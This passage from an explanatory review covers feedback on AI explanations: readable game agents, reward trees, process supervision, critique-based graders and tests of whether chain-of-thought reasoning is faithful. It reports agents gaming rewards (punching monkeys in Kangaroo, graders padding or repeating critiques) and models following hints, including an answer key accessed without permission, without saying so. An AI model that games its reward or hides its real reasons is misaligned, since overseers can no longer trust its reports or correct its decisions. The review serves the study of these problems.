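Ordinary neural network agents had a similar fault, which their explanations had hidden. Importance maps, which show the parts of the screen that influence a decision, highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a sensible player. But when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible while leaving it in play, both kinds of agent did about as badly as an agent that moves at random.

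A drop like this doesn't prove that an agent relied on the wrong thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) notes that an agent may also fail in an altered game because it adapts poorly to any change. The SCoBot's tree provides the missing evidence, since anyone can see which distance it tests.

To correct the fault, the researchers removed the opponent from the objects the agent could consider. The resulting agents could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In the ordinary game, they averaged 17.5 on a scale from −21 to 21, compared with 17.2 for uncorrected SCoBots and 16.4 for the neural network agents. Neither the fault nor the repair could be detected from these scores alone. The corrected agents also lost some other concepts, including colour, but removing the opponent's paddle is the obvious reason they perform differently from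 the uncorrected agents when the opponent is hidden.

Removing a concept stops an agent from relying on it, but also prevents the agent from using it in helpful ways. A skilled player might use the opponent's position to aim past it. Without that information, the corrected agents had to rely on steep shots that the opponent struggles to return. Delfosse and colleagues also describe a narrower correction, which removes only the distance between the two paddles. In lending, a similar correction might remove the comparison between an applicant's postcode and the bank's average while keeping a separate measure of flood risk.

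Their other games show that an expert's corrections can be very useful but are not always right:

- **Kangaroo.** The aim is to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the way pays better, so agents stay and punch. With an extra reward for moving towards the baby, the corrected agents completed the level in every evaluation.
- **Skiing.** The researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the flags it had to ski between, and it learned to stop between them. They had to add a reward for speed.
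- **Boxing.** The average score fell from 97.1 to 69.0 after the researchers removed concepts they considered unimportant.

Of these games, Kangaroo is the closest to a fairness problem, because its reward leaves out what people want from the agent. The researchers, who knew both the games and the system well, were the operators in all of these games, and the study had no outside participants.

An agent that uses named concepts can still learn a shortcut. According to *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025), agents that reason symbolically about objects also follow the paddle in Pong, because describing the game in terms of objects leaves the correlation intact. Their advantage is that an expert can find and remove the shortcut. The paper describes automatic methods for doing this as underexplored.

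### Reward functions written as trees

A tree can also describe the reward function while the policy remains a neural network. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn reward trees from choices between trajectories. Each leaf covers a set of situations and gives them all the same reward. For a lender, one leaf might cover approvals of applicants with an income of at least 0.4.

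The program first uses the choices to estimate a total score for each trajectory. The choices don't show how much each step contributed, so the program divides the score equally among the steps. A leaf's reward is the average of the shares that fall into it. For example, if one batch of ten loan decisions has a score of 10 and another has a score of −10, each decision in the first batch receives 1 and each in the second receives −1. A leaf with eight decisions from the first batch and two from the second then has a reward of (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The program adds tests that separate high shares from low ones, then prunes the tree to balance its fit to the choices against its number of leaves.

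Dividing the credit equally can reward a leaf because of a coincidence. If eight applicants in the better batch and two in the worse one happened to come from rich districts, a leaf for rich districts would also get a reward of 0.6, even if the operator had never thought about postcode.

Bewley and Lecue collected choices from 62 people, using about 600 comparisons for each of four simulated tasks. The agents learned to land a spacecraft and balance a pendulum, but they failed to reach the food in a maze and did badly at driving a car to a randomly placed goal. Agents had come close to normal performance in all four tasks when a similar number of comparisons came from a program that used the true reward.

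The car's reward tree had eight leaves, and reading it explained the failure. The tree sensibly gave a reward of 0.61 for being very close to the goal and 0.05 for being fairly close. Farther away, it penalised the car for leaving a narrow corridor around its starting line and rewarded it for facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful drives in the data were to goals straight ahead, and these drives rarely left the corridor. In one later episode, the car drove straight ahead with the goal behind it, and the learned reward still ranked the episode in the top 10%.

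The 62 people judged only trajectories, so they gave outcome feedback. The researchers read the tree afterwards. An operator who read the tree could delete its tests for the corridor and the direction, but Bewley and Lecue did not try this. They suggest using more balanced data, or collecting comparisons while the agent is still learning.

The researchers tried the second approach with one person and two of the tasks. In the first attempt, the program stopped updating the spacecraft's reward too early. The tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the spacecraft crashed. When the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the person had time to see the crashes and respond to them. The new tree penalised falling too fast, and the landings became softer.

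Bewley, Lawry and Richards measured how much performance agents lose when their reward is readable, in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023). They trained agents to fly a simulated jet, using 1,000 comparisons made by a program. The table shows the median loss over ten runs, where 0 means the agent flew as well as one given the true reward and 1 means it flew as badly as a random policy. A negative loss means it flew better than the agent given the true reward.

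| Task | Neural network reward | Reward tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow another jet's path | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase another jet | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 |

Using trees reduced performance somewhat, but they had only about 20 leaves, so a person could check them line by line. The best tree for the chase had 17. It correctly gave a low reward for flying below an altitude of 50 but had not learned that the ideal distance from the other jet was 20, because its lowest cut-off for distance was 43.3. Bewley and colleagues could also trace a reward back to the choices behind it. In 49 comparisons, one trajectory had flown too low and the other had reached the neighbouring leaf without doing so, and the program had chosen the second every time. If a leaf looked wrong, an operator could review the choices that produced it.

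Reward trees also tolerate mistakes much better than REVEALE's strict constraints, under which one wrong answer can rule out the intended reward. Performance didn't drop much until the simulated operator was wrong in about 20% of comparisons. But the policy could still rely on postcode, as it could with any corrected reward.

### The price of readability

Someone has to name the concepts in advance. Bewley and colleagues chose 30 features for the jet with help from engineers. SCoBots took the positions of objects from the game's memory, where they are almost perfectly accurate. When Delfosse and colleagues added detection errors to neural network versions of these agents, performance dropped noticeably in only one game, so some inaccuracy may be acceptable.

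A missing concept is harder to deal with. SCoBots, for example, have no way to describe the maze in *Ms. Pac-Man*. In lending, flood risk would also be missing if the bank's list included only postcode. Some concepts are also hard to define. A borrower's reliability, for instance, is not as easy to perceive as a paddle. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, notes that most work on concept bottlenecks assumes concepts that are easy to perceive, and that researchers rarely test with people whether the concepts make a model easier to understand.

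Trees also become unreadable as they grow. Each level of tests can double the number of leaves, so a tree with ten levels, the maximum in the PASTEL experiments, can have 1,024 leaves. At ten seconds per leaf, an officer would need almost three hours to read it. Changing a test near the top could alter hundreds of the rules below it.

Well-chosen concepts can keep a tree small. A tree with the concept "income minus debt" needs only one test for the rule "approve if income exceeds debt", while a tree that can test only income and debt separately needs a long series of cut-offs to approximate it. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations between objects, the trees did worse in six of the nine games. Neural networks did significantly worse in only one, because they can learn to compute the relations.

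Even a small tree doesn't suit everyone. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) tested different explanations of an agent on 231 online participants. Trees helped people predict the agent's actions significantly better than text did, but participants rated a modified version of the text as more useful than the tree. Those with little experience of computer science also made better predictions with the modified text. Many loan officers presumably have little such experience, so a bank could give them a text description. It would have to match the tree exactly, or their corrections would address rules that the agent doesn't follow.

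## Judging the written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an operator can judge it line by line without learning to read weights or trees. Researchers call training on such judgements process supervision, and they developed it mostly on mathematics, where people can usually agree on whether a step is right. Process supervision treats the written steps as the reasons for the answer, though they may not be what produced it.

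### From labelled steps to a reward

The usual terms of reinforcement learning apply to a language model's written reasoning. The model is the policy, the state is the problem plus the steps written so far, and the action is the next step. Feedback can come either after the answer or after every step.

Suppose a borrower misses 2 payments a year for 2 years, and each missed payment costs a fee of 40 plus 10 for administration. A model has to calculate the total charges, and it writes:

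1. Each missed payment costs 40 + 10 = 50.
2. The borrower missed 2 + 2 = 4 payments.
3. The charges come to 4 × 50 = 200.

Step 2 adds the payments per year to the number of years when it should multiply them. The answer is still right because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. Over three years, the same method would give 5 missed payments instead of 6, and charges of 250 instead of 300.

| Step | Label based on the outcome | Label based on the process |
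| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | correct | correct |
| 2 | correct | incorrect |
| 3 | correct | incorrect |

The outcome labels are all "correct" because 200 matches the known answer. For the process labels, a person finds the first major mistake, and that step and every later one count as incorrect. This includes step 3, which multiplies correctly but depends on a faulty step.

People can't label every solution that a model writes during training, so a second model learns to predict their labels. For each step, this *process reward model* estimates the probability that the solution is correct up to that point. If a three-step solution gets probabilities of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.09, the last one can serve as the score for the whole solution.

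Some process reward models score each step on its own, and a program then has to combine the scores. If the scores are 0.98, 0.10 and 0.95, multiplying them gives 0.09, while averaging them gives 0.68 and largely hides the mistake in the second step.

A program can use the scores to pick the best of many solutions without changing the language model. To train the model, the program can generate many candidates for the next step, keep the highest-scoring one, continue from there, and have the model learn to imitate the finished solution.

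### Right answers with faulty steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. The researchers removed about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or a problem was ambiguous. That left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

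The study measured answer errors and reasoning errors separately. The answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. The reasoning error is the share of solutions with at least one faulty step, counted only among those with a right final answer. The solution about missed payments would therefore count only towards the reasoning error. People judged the reasoning on 200 problems for each model.

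| Training | How the program chose a solution | Answer error | Reasoning error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
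| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on step scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained only on final answers got nearly as many answers right as models trained to imitate human solutions, but their reasoning was much worse. One of them correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote in its reasoning that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

The outcome reward model reduced reasoning errors surprisingly well, given that its training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They caution that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where a faulty step is less likely to make the final answer wrong. On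 the lending records, for example, nothing in an outcome reward model's training would lead it to score the postcode rule lower.

People often disagreed about grade-school reasoning even when they had a reference solution. The 19.8% is an average over two raters. The figure is 7.9% if we count only solutions that both raters judged faulty, and 31.7% if we count those that at least one did. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is far too small to rank the two reward models.

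Process scores can also show when a model should not answer. When the imitating model skipped the 30% of questions on which the process reward model was least confident, its answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. A bank could use such scores to decide which applications to pass to an officer.

Uesato and colleagues give another argument for judging steps. An assistant rewarded for overall user satisfaction could gain by steering people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people judge each action by itself, a later change in their preferences doesn't increase the reward for that action. But the judge has to know what a good action looks like. Anyone can score a computer chip by its power consumption, but only an expert can say whether a step in designing it was sensible.

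Lightman and colleagues (2023) made the comparison on MATH, a harder set of problems, and collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. In their experiments, process supervision also produced clearly better answers, and the process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. The labels were more useful when a program chose which solutions people labeled. The harder problems and far larger number of labels may explain why they found a bigger advantage than Uesato and colleagues. However, the 78% measures only correct answers, not how many of them rested on faulty steps.

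### Step labels without people

Most later work has tried to reduce the need for human labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes expert labelling as costly and hard to scale, and explains a common substitute. A program has a model complete a solution many times from a given step, then labels the step with the share of completions that reach the right answer.

The method works when a mistake changes the answer. But if a model continues from "2 + 2 = 4 payments", nearly every completion will reach the correct answer of 200, so the faulty step gets a high label. Like outcome feedback, the method misses mistakes that don't change the answer.

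Other graders write an explanation instead of giving only a score. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains such a grader for systems that look up documents, where a step can be logical but not supported by them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions graders that learn from formal verification tools instead of human labels. Step grading has also spread beyond mathematics to science and medicine, and *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to instructions for biological experiments.

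Learned graders also have weaknesses. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites research from 2024 in which process reward models generally failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They also did worse than language models simply prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit the grader's flaws without reasoning any better.

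In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that direct human evaluation is becoming more expensive as models write longer reasoning and act over more steps. They describe a shift from people judging each output to reusable graders, and then to rewards that need no human feedback. They warn that such rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

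There is also a theoretical case against collecting step labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the training data cover the possible solutions well enough, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. If a program can check answers or generate continuations, it can also use outcomes to calculate an ideal step reward, the *advantage*, which is how much a step improves the expected result compared with the policy's average choice.

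That result is about reaching good outcomes. The advantage of a step that adds 2 and 2 isn't negative if the model would get the right answer with or without it. An officer who objects to the use of postcode wants something that the outcomes don't measure, so the theorem is no reason for the bank to stop asking for the officer's judgement.

### Comparing a grader's reasons with people's

Language models also grade other models' answers. A *generative reward model* reads two answers to the same question, writes a critique of them and chooses the better one. Here the grader writes the explanation, not the agent in training. The grader's reasons still matter because its choices become the agent's reward.

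A grader that chooses between two answers can be right half the time by guessing. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct choice came with a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people had compared pairs of answers and explained their views in writing, and they used Google's Gemini to identify flawed critiques by comparing them with the human ones. Among correct choices, the share with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller specialised grader. Such mismatches were rare in mathematics, because a right answer is hard to guess from so many possibilities.

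The researchers then turned this comparison into a reward. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracts the main points from the grader's critique and from the human one and scores their overlap. The score, F1, combines *precision*, the share of the grader's points that match a human point, with *recall*, the share of the human points that the grader found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

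Suppose a person made three points and the grader made four, two of which match. Precision is 0.50, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. The reward is then:

- 0 if the grader chose the wrong answer
- 1 if it chose the right answer but F1 is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if it chose the right answer and F1 is above 0.5

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the value of a good critique, and output in the wrong format receives a reward of −1. Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues also rewarded good critiques that led to wrong choices.

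The people in this dataset had criticised the chatbots' answers, and their critiques were the standard for the grader's. During training, a language model did all the matching between the two, and nobody read the grader's critiques or responded to them.

The human text seems to matter. The researchers labelled 49 of the grader's critiques and tested how well language models could tell the correct ones from the flawed ones. GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time on its own and 86% of the time when it could compare the main points with a human critique. For Gemini, the figures were 73% and 92%. The gains are large, though the figures are rough because there were only 49 examples.

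Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training comparisons had a human critique. For the other 78%, another model predicted the reward that the grader's critique would have earned if it had been checked against a human one. This model learned from the comparisons that had human critiques, and it kept learning as the grader changed. In a smaller experiment, rewarding critiques only where human ones existed, and judging the remaining data by outcome alone, worked worse than ignoring the critiques. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the two kinds of reward.

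Across seven benchmarks, the smaller of the two graders averaged 63.4% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an outcome-only grader, which was trained the same way but without the reward for critiques. (The published average of 64.8% doesn't match the seven scores.) The benefit was larger when the graders were used to train chatbots. The chatbot trained with the new grader won 52% of comparisons against the one trained with the outcome-only grader and lost 39%. Four language models judged these comparisons, and the winning margin ranged from about 5 to 23 percentage points depending on the judge.

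Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human critiques are expensive, that good ones are hard to obtain, and that critiques from one population may not suit another with different preferences. Each training step took 26% longer for the smaller grader and 17% longer for the larger one, and the outside model that matched the critiques was an added cost.

The graders learned to exploit the matching. When the reward used recall alone, a grader wrote more and more points until some of them matched. With F1, a grader trained for long enough began repeating the same critique. The researchers therefore instructed the matching model to check for repetition.

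### Matching individual reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use the same human critiques but compare them reason by reason. GPT-5 splits each critique into specific points, such as "exceeds the 100-character limit". A second language model then matches these points with the grader's reasons. Each reason can match only one point, which prevents one vague remark from counting several times, and every match receives a score between 0 and 1. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the human points that the grader recovered:

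RC = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ/Hₖ

N is the number of comparisons, Hₖ is the number of human points in comparison k, and Sₖ is the total score of the matches.

In one example, a user asked for short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. People preferred answer B to answer A and gave four reasons, including that A left out the game's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini also chose B. The reasons from o3 matched three of the four, for a score of 75%, while those from o3-mini matched none. It cited as strengths B's emoji and its heading, which described the texts as under 100 characters, but did not check their length.

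The best of the 19 language models tested had a rationale consistency of only around 40%. o3-mini scored almost half as high as o3, although they chose the better answer about equally often. The scores barely changed when a different language model did the matching. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* calls right choices for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", which usually means that a model behaves well in training to hide different goals. The experiment measured disagreement with people's reasons, which is not evidence of hidden goals.

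To train a grader, the researchers multiply a score for its reasons by a score for its choice, which is 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score for reasons is higher when the reasons that match points people made come early in the grader's list. Suppose people made four points and the grader's first and third reasons match two of them. The first match counts for 1 and the second for 2/3, because two of the first three reasons match. Dividing the sum by the four points people made gives 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons were the ones that matched, the score would be (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16.

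Both factors are necessary because graders rewarded only for their reasons learned to make choices that contradicted those reasons. Extra reasons at the end of the list don't lower the score, so this reward may also encourage padding.

The table shows the accuracy of graders based on two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. RM-Bench tests whether a grader detects subtle differences without being affected by style, and JudgeBench tests difficult knowledge and reasoning.

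| Base model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | Choice only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Choice and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Choice only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | Choice and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Rewarding only the model's choice made its reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, rationale consistency was 25.1% before training, 21.1% after training on choices alone, and 37.2% after training on both choices and reasons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% with training on choices alone, but fell almost to zero with training on both. A language model assigned these labels too.

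The improvement carried over poorly to creative writing, for which different people had written the critiques. Training on both choices and rationales raised rationale consistency there only from 23.9% to 25.3%, though training on choices alone lowered it to 16.8%. A chatbot trained with the grader trained on both still scored 69.1% at creative writing on a standard benchmark, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the choice-only grader.

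Wang and colleagues state that their method still needs high-quality human annotation, which limits its scale. Such annotation was noisy in their creative-writing data. Three people annotated each of 350 samples, and 207 were left after the researchers removed those on which the annotators disagreed. For HelpSteer3, the researchers instructed GPT-5 to ignore conflicting statements when it split up the critiques.

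Removing disagreement gives a cleaner training signal, but in a bank it could also remove disputes about what is fair. If one officer wrote that postcode should count and another wrote that it should not, the program would drop both comments and the grader would learn nothing about postcode. If every officer cited a "good district" as a reason for approval, the grader would get a higher reward for citing it too. Both methods teach a grader to give the reasons people give, whether or not those reasons are fair.

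A bank could instead write down the principles a grader should apply, such as "ignore postcode except to assess flood risk", which would settle the officers' disagreement before training. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* includes results for Principles-Qwen32B, a grader that identifies which of a set of judging principles apply. It chose correctly in 95.5% of RM-Bench's safety comparisons, against 93.6% for the larger grader trained on human reasons, but its average across the two benchmarks was slightly lower (83.8% against 84.6%). The two graders differ in more than their use of principles, so the results don't isolate the effect of writing them down. Even if a grader recognises safe answers, an agent trained with it may not follow the rules.

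### Judging all the reasoning or only a summary

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small language models to make fewer false statements and tested how much of the models' reasoning a judge should see. The judge was a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the training used no human critique. For long answers, the judge split the text into separate claims and checked each against reference documents. The main part of the reward was 1 if the documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise.

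In one version the judge checked the entire reasoning, and in another it checked only the final answer. In a third, the model finished reasoning and then wrote a summary for the judge to check.

Judging the entire reasoning helped when the model had to answer from a supplied document, but hurt performance on LongFact, a test of general knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge may have treated tentative ideas as final claims. For example, a lending model might write, "The postcode suggests a high risk, but bank policy excludes postcode, so I will use income." A judge that checked each clause separately could penalise the model for considering postcode, even though it went on to exclude it.

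The table shows the share of responses in which every claim was correct. The 7B and 4B models have about 7 and 4 billion parameters. Facts Grounding uses supplied documents, while FactScore and LongFact do not.

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Answer judged | Summary judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | Facts Grounding | 35.0% | 82.3% | 79.4% |
| 7B | FactScore | 1.0% | 21.2% | 10.0% |
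| 7B | LongFact | 32.0% | 43.0% | 51.5% |
| 4B | Facts Grounding | 47.1% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| 4B | FactScore | 5.0% | 44.0% | 44.2% |
| 4B | LongFact | 38.0% | 74.7% | 73.0% |

Wang and colleagues preferred summaries as the most balanced option, but on this measure summaries were clearly better in only one of the six rows. They look better for the 4B model on FactScore when each claim counts separately, with 75.7% of claims correct against 52.2%. A refusal counts as fully correct in the table, and the trained 4B model refused about 30% of FactScore questions. Most of the improvement over the untrained models occurred even when the reasoning was not judged.

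### Tracing a bad answer to training comparisons

A bad answer can also come from the preferences the reward model trained on. In the unlearning method by Liu and colleagues, existing reward models score the answers, and people only set the score below which an answer counts as bad.

The reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, its features, just before it calculates the reward. Each training comparison also has a list, calculated by subtracting the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's. The program looks for comparisons whose lists have a weighted average equal to the bad answer's features. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one.

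Suppose the features measure length and flattery, and a bad answer has the values (0.6, 0.4). In one training comparison, the preferred answer was longer than the rejected one, a difference of (1, 0). In another, the preferred answer was more flattering, a difference of (0, 1). Adding these differences with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives the bad answer's values. If the reward model scored the preferred answers 2 and 3 points above the rejected ones, the two comparisons account for the bad answer's reward of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4.

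Many sets of comparisons might fit, so the program looks for one whose lists are close to the bad answer's features. Because testing every set would take too long, it starts with the closest comparison and adds others until their weighted average matches those features. When no exact match is possible, it tries to match the nearest features a weighted average can produce.

The program then changes the reward model to make the preferences recorded in those comparisons less probable. Next, it trains the language model to score higher under the corrected reward model on the questions the language model had answered badly. A penalty keeps the language model's responses to the other questions close to what they were.

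A mathematical match doesn't prove that these comparisons caused the bad answer. Training a new reward model without them would be a more direct test. The reward model may also have learned something useful from some of them, such as a preference for detailed answers to medical questions. An operator could review the comparisons and decide which ones the reward model should unlearn, but the method doesn't include this step.

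## Whether the explanation reports the agent's real reasons

Rationale feedback works only if correcting an explanation also corrects the decision behind it. That depends on *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reports what determined the decision. If an explanation can change while the decision rule stays the same, an operator's critique may correct only the explanation. For example, if a loan officer objects to the use of postcodes, the agent might stop citing them but keep rejecting the same people.

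### A threshold that gradients miss

Suppose the reward for approving an applicant is 1 when postcode wealth exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and income has no effect. For an applicant at 0.8, moving to 0.81 leaves the reward at 1, so the gradient is zero, as it is for an applicant at 0.2. The gradient is undefined at exactly 0.5, where the reward jumps, but hardly any applicant will be there. The explanation therefore reports that postcode wealth has no influence, even though it alone determines the reward.

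An officer who thinks postcode should not count would approve this explanation. Under REVEALE, the approval would count as confirming the reward function. A penalty on sensitivity to postcode would be zero, so neither method would change anything.

Neural networks usually learn a steep slope instead of a sudden jump, but the problem remains. Take the reward σ(k(x − 0.5)), where x is postcode wealth and k sets the steepness, and let the agent approve whenever the reward exceeds 0.5. Every positive k then produces exactly the same approvals, while the gradients differ greatly:

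| Steepness | Gradient at x = 0.5 | Gradient at x = 0.6 | Gradient at x = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 10 | 2.5 | 1.97 | 0.45 |
| k = 50 | 12.5 | 0.33 | 0.00002 |
| Sudden jump | undefined | 0 | 0 |

If every applicant the officer marks is at least 0.1 away from the threshold, raising k from 10 to 50 lowers the penalty for all of them without changing any decision. The steep slope would show up only if the records include applicants very close to 0.5.

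LIME fits a linear formula to nearby cases, so whether it finds the threshold depends on how wide a range of cases it uses, a setting that the officer probably never sees. For an applicant whose postcode wealth is 0.8, neighbours between 0.7 and 0.9 all have a reward of 1, so LIME would report no influence either. Neighbours between 0.3 and 1 would reveal the influence. A counterfactual case is more informative here, because it shows that lowering postcode wealth from 0.8 to 0.5 takes the reward from 1 to 0.

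Two earlier examples are the digit classifier whose correction looked complete in gradient explanations but not in LIME ones, and the Pong agents whose importance maps looked sensible even though the agents couldn't play without seeing the opponent's paddle.

### Explanations that are part of the rule

A linear reward doesn't have this problem, because its gradient is just its weights, and neither does a readable tree that makes the decisions itself. In both cases, changing the explanation changes the rule. For example, if an applicant has an income of 0.8 and a postcode wealth of 0.3, changing a linear reward's weights on income and postcode wealth from (0, 1) to (1, 0) raises the applicant's score from 0.3 to 0.8.

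These explanations are faithful by construction only to what they directly describe, such as a decision tree or a set of reward weights. A tree copied from a neural network can still misrepresent the network, and reward weights don't describe the policy.

Some written reasoning can have a similar guarantee. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a method by Lyu et al. in which a language model translates a question into a program, which then produces the answer. Anyone can check how the program reached that answer. But the program doesn't show why the model wrote those instructions and not others, and Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that are hard to translate into code.

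### How often written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Researchers have to measure the faithfulness of ordinary written reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*. In a common test, they add a hint to a question and, if the hint changes the answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Young ran this test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each model answered a question first without a hint and then six more times, each time with a different hint towards the same wrong option. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the option, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. A third presented it as the answer in the question's metadata, a fourth as the answer an automated grader expected, and a fifth as the answer in a key that someone had accessed without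 permission. The sixth only moved the option to first place. Young left it out of the main comparison because it adds no text for the reasoning to mention.

A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the suggested option, which happened 10,276 times with the five text hints. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and found that it did in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to the rate, which was 56.3% for one model with 32 billion parameters and 81.0% for another of the same size.

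Young also tried a second way of counting, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. That gave 82.6% overall, and quite a different picture of which hints go unmentioned:

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
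| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What a grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key accessed without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other, probably because a keyword search counts any mention. A model can write that a professor favours an option and then argue for it on other grounds, as if the professor's view had made no difference. Young didn't have people label a sample of cases, so there is no independent standard for choosing between the two columns.

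Acknowledgement rates also vary a lot between studies. Chen et al. (2025), whose design Young adapted, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. Young suggests it was higher because the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier study, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

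Which text the operator reads also matters. Reasoning models write a long draft, called the thinking, before their answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keywords to sort 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. The thinking mentioned the hint but the answer didn't in 55.4% of cases, both mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. An officer who read only the answers would have found the hint mentioned in about a third of cases. A mention found by keyword also isn't necessarily an admission that the model relied on the hint.

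Some researchers object to counting mentions at all. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, because the hint may work by changing the argument. In one example, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay unobstructed, which supported the hinted answer. The paper therefore estimates how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning and how much bypasses it.

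This is a reasonable definition of faithfulness, but it may not be enough for an officer who objects to the use of postcode. A lending model might describe a steady income as "unstable" because the applicant lives in a poor area, then deny the loan because of the "unstable" income. The description did contribute to the denial. But the officer would criticise the model's assessment of the income rather than its use of postcode, and postcode could still distort its assessment of the next applicant's savings.

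None of these rates carries over directly to lending, where nobody plants the postcode as a hint. How often a model acknowledges an influence evidently depends heavily on the kind of influence. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Testing with critiques or training on them

An imperfect explanation can still be a useful test. Suppose a bank trains 100 candidate agents, half of which rely on postcode, and an officer who reads their reasoning catches 70% of those and passes all the others. Of the 65 agents that pass, 15 rely on postcode, which is 23%, compared with 50% before the review. The bank can discard the agents that fail, train more, and expect about the same share of postcode-reliant agents among those that pass, as long as the officer keeps catching 70%.

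If the officer's verdicts become part of the reward, the bank can no longer rely on the explanations to report the agent's real reasons. Training a model against judgements of its reasoning can make the reasoning less informative about how the model reaches its decisions.

The bank would also find it hard to tell whether such training had worked. Suppose postcode used to change 100 decisions and the agent mentioned it in its reasoning for 70 of them, but after training the agent mentions it for only seven. The officer can't tell from those seven mentions whether postcode now changes ten decisions and the agent still mentions it 70% of the time, or postcode still changes all 100 and the agent mentions it only 7% of the time.

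Training doesn't always have this effect. Young cites research in which fine-tuning models for consistent reasoning narrowed the gap between their stated and actual reasons. Leaving the reasoning out of training doesn't make it faithful, either. Young reports that Chen et al. found reinforcement learning on outcomes made reasoning only modestly more faithful before the improvement levelled off.

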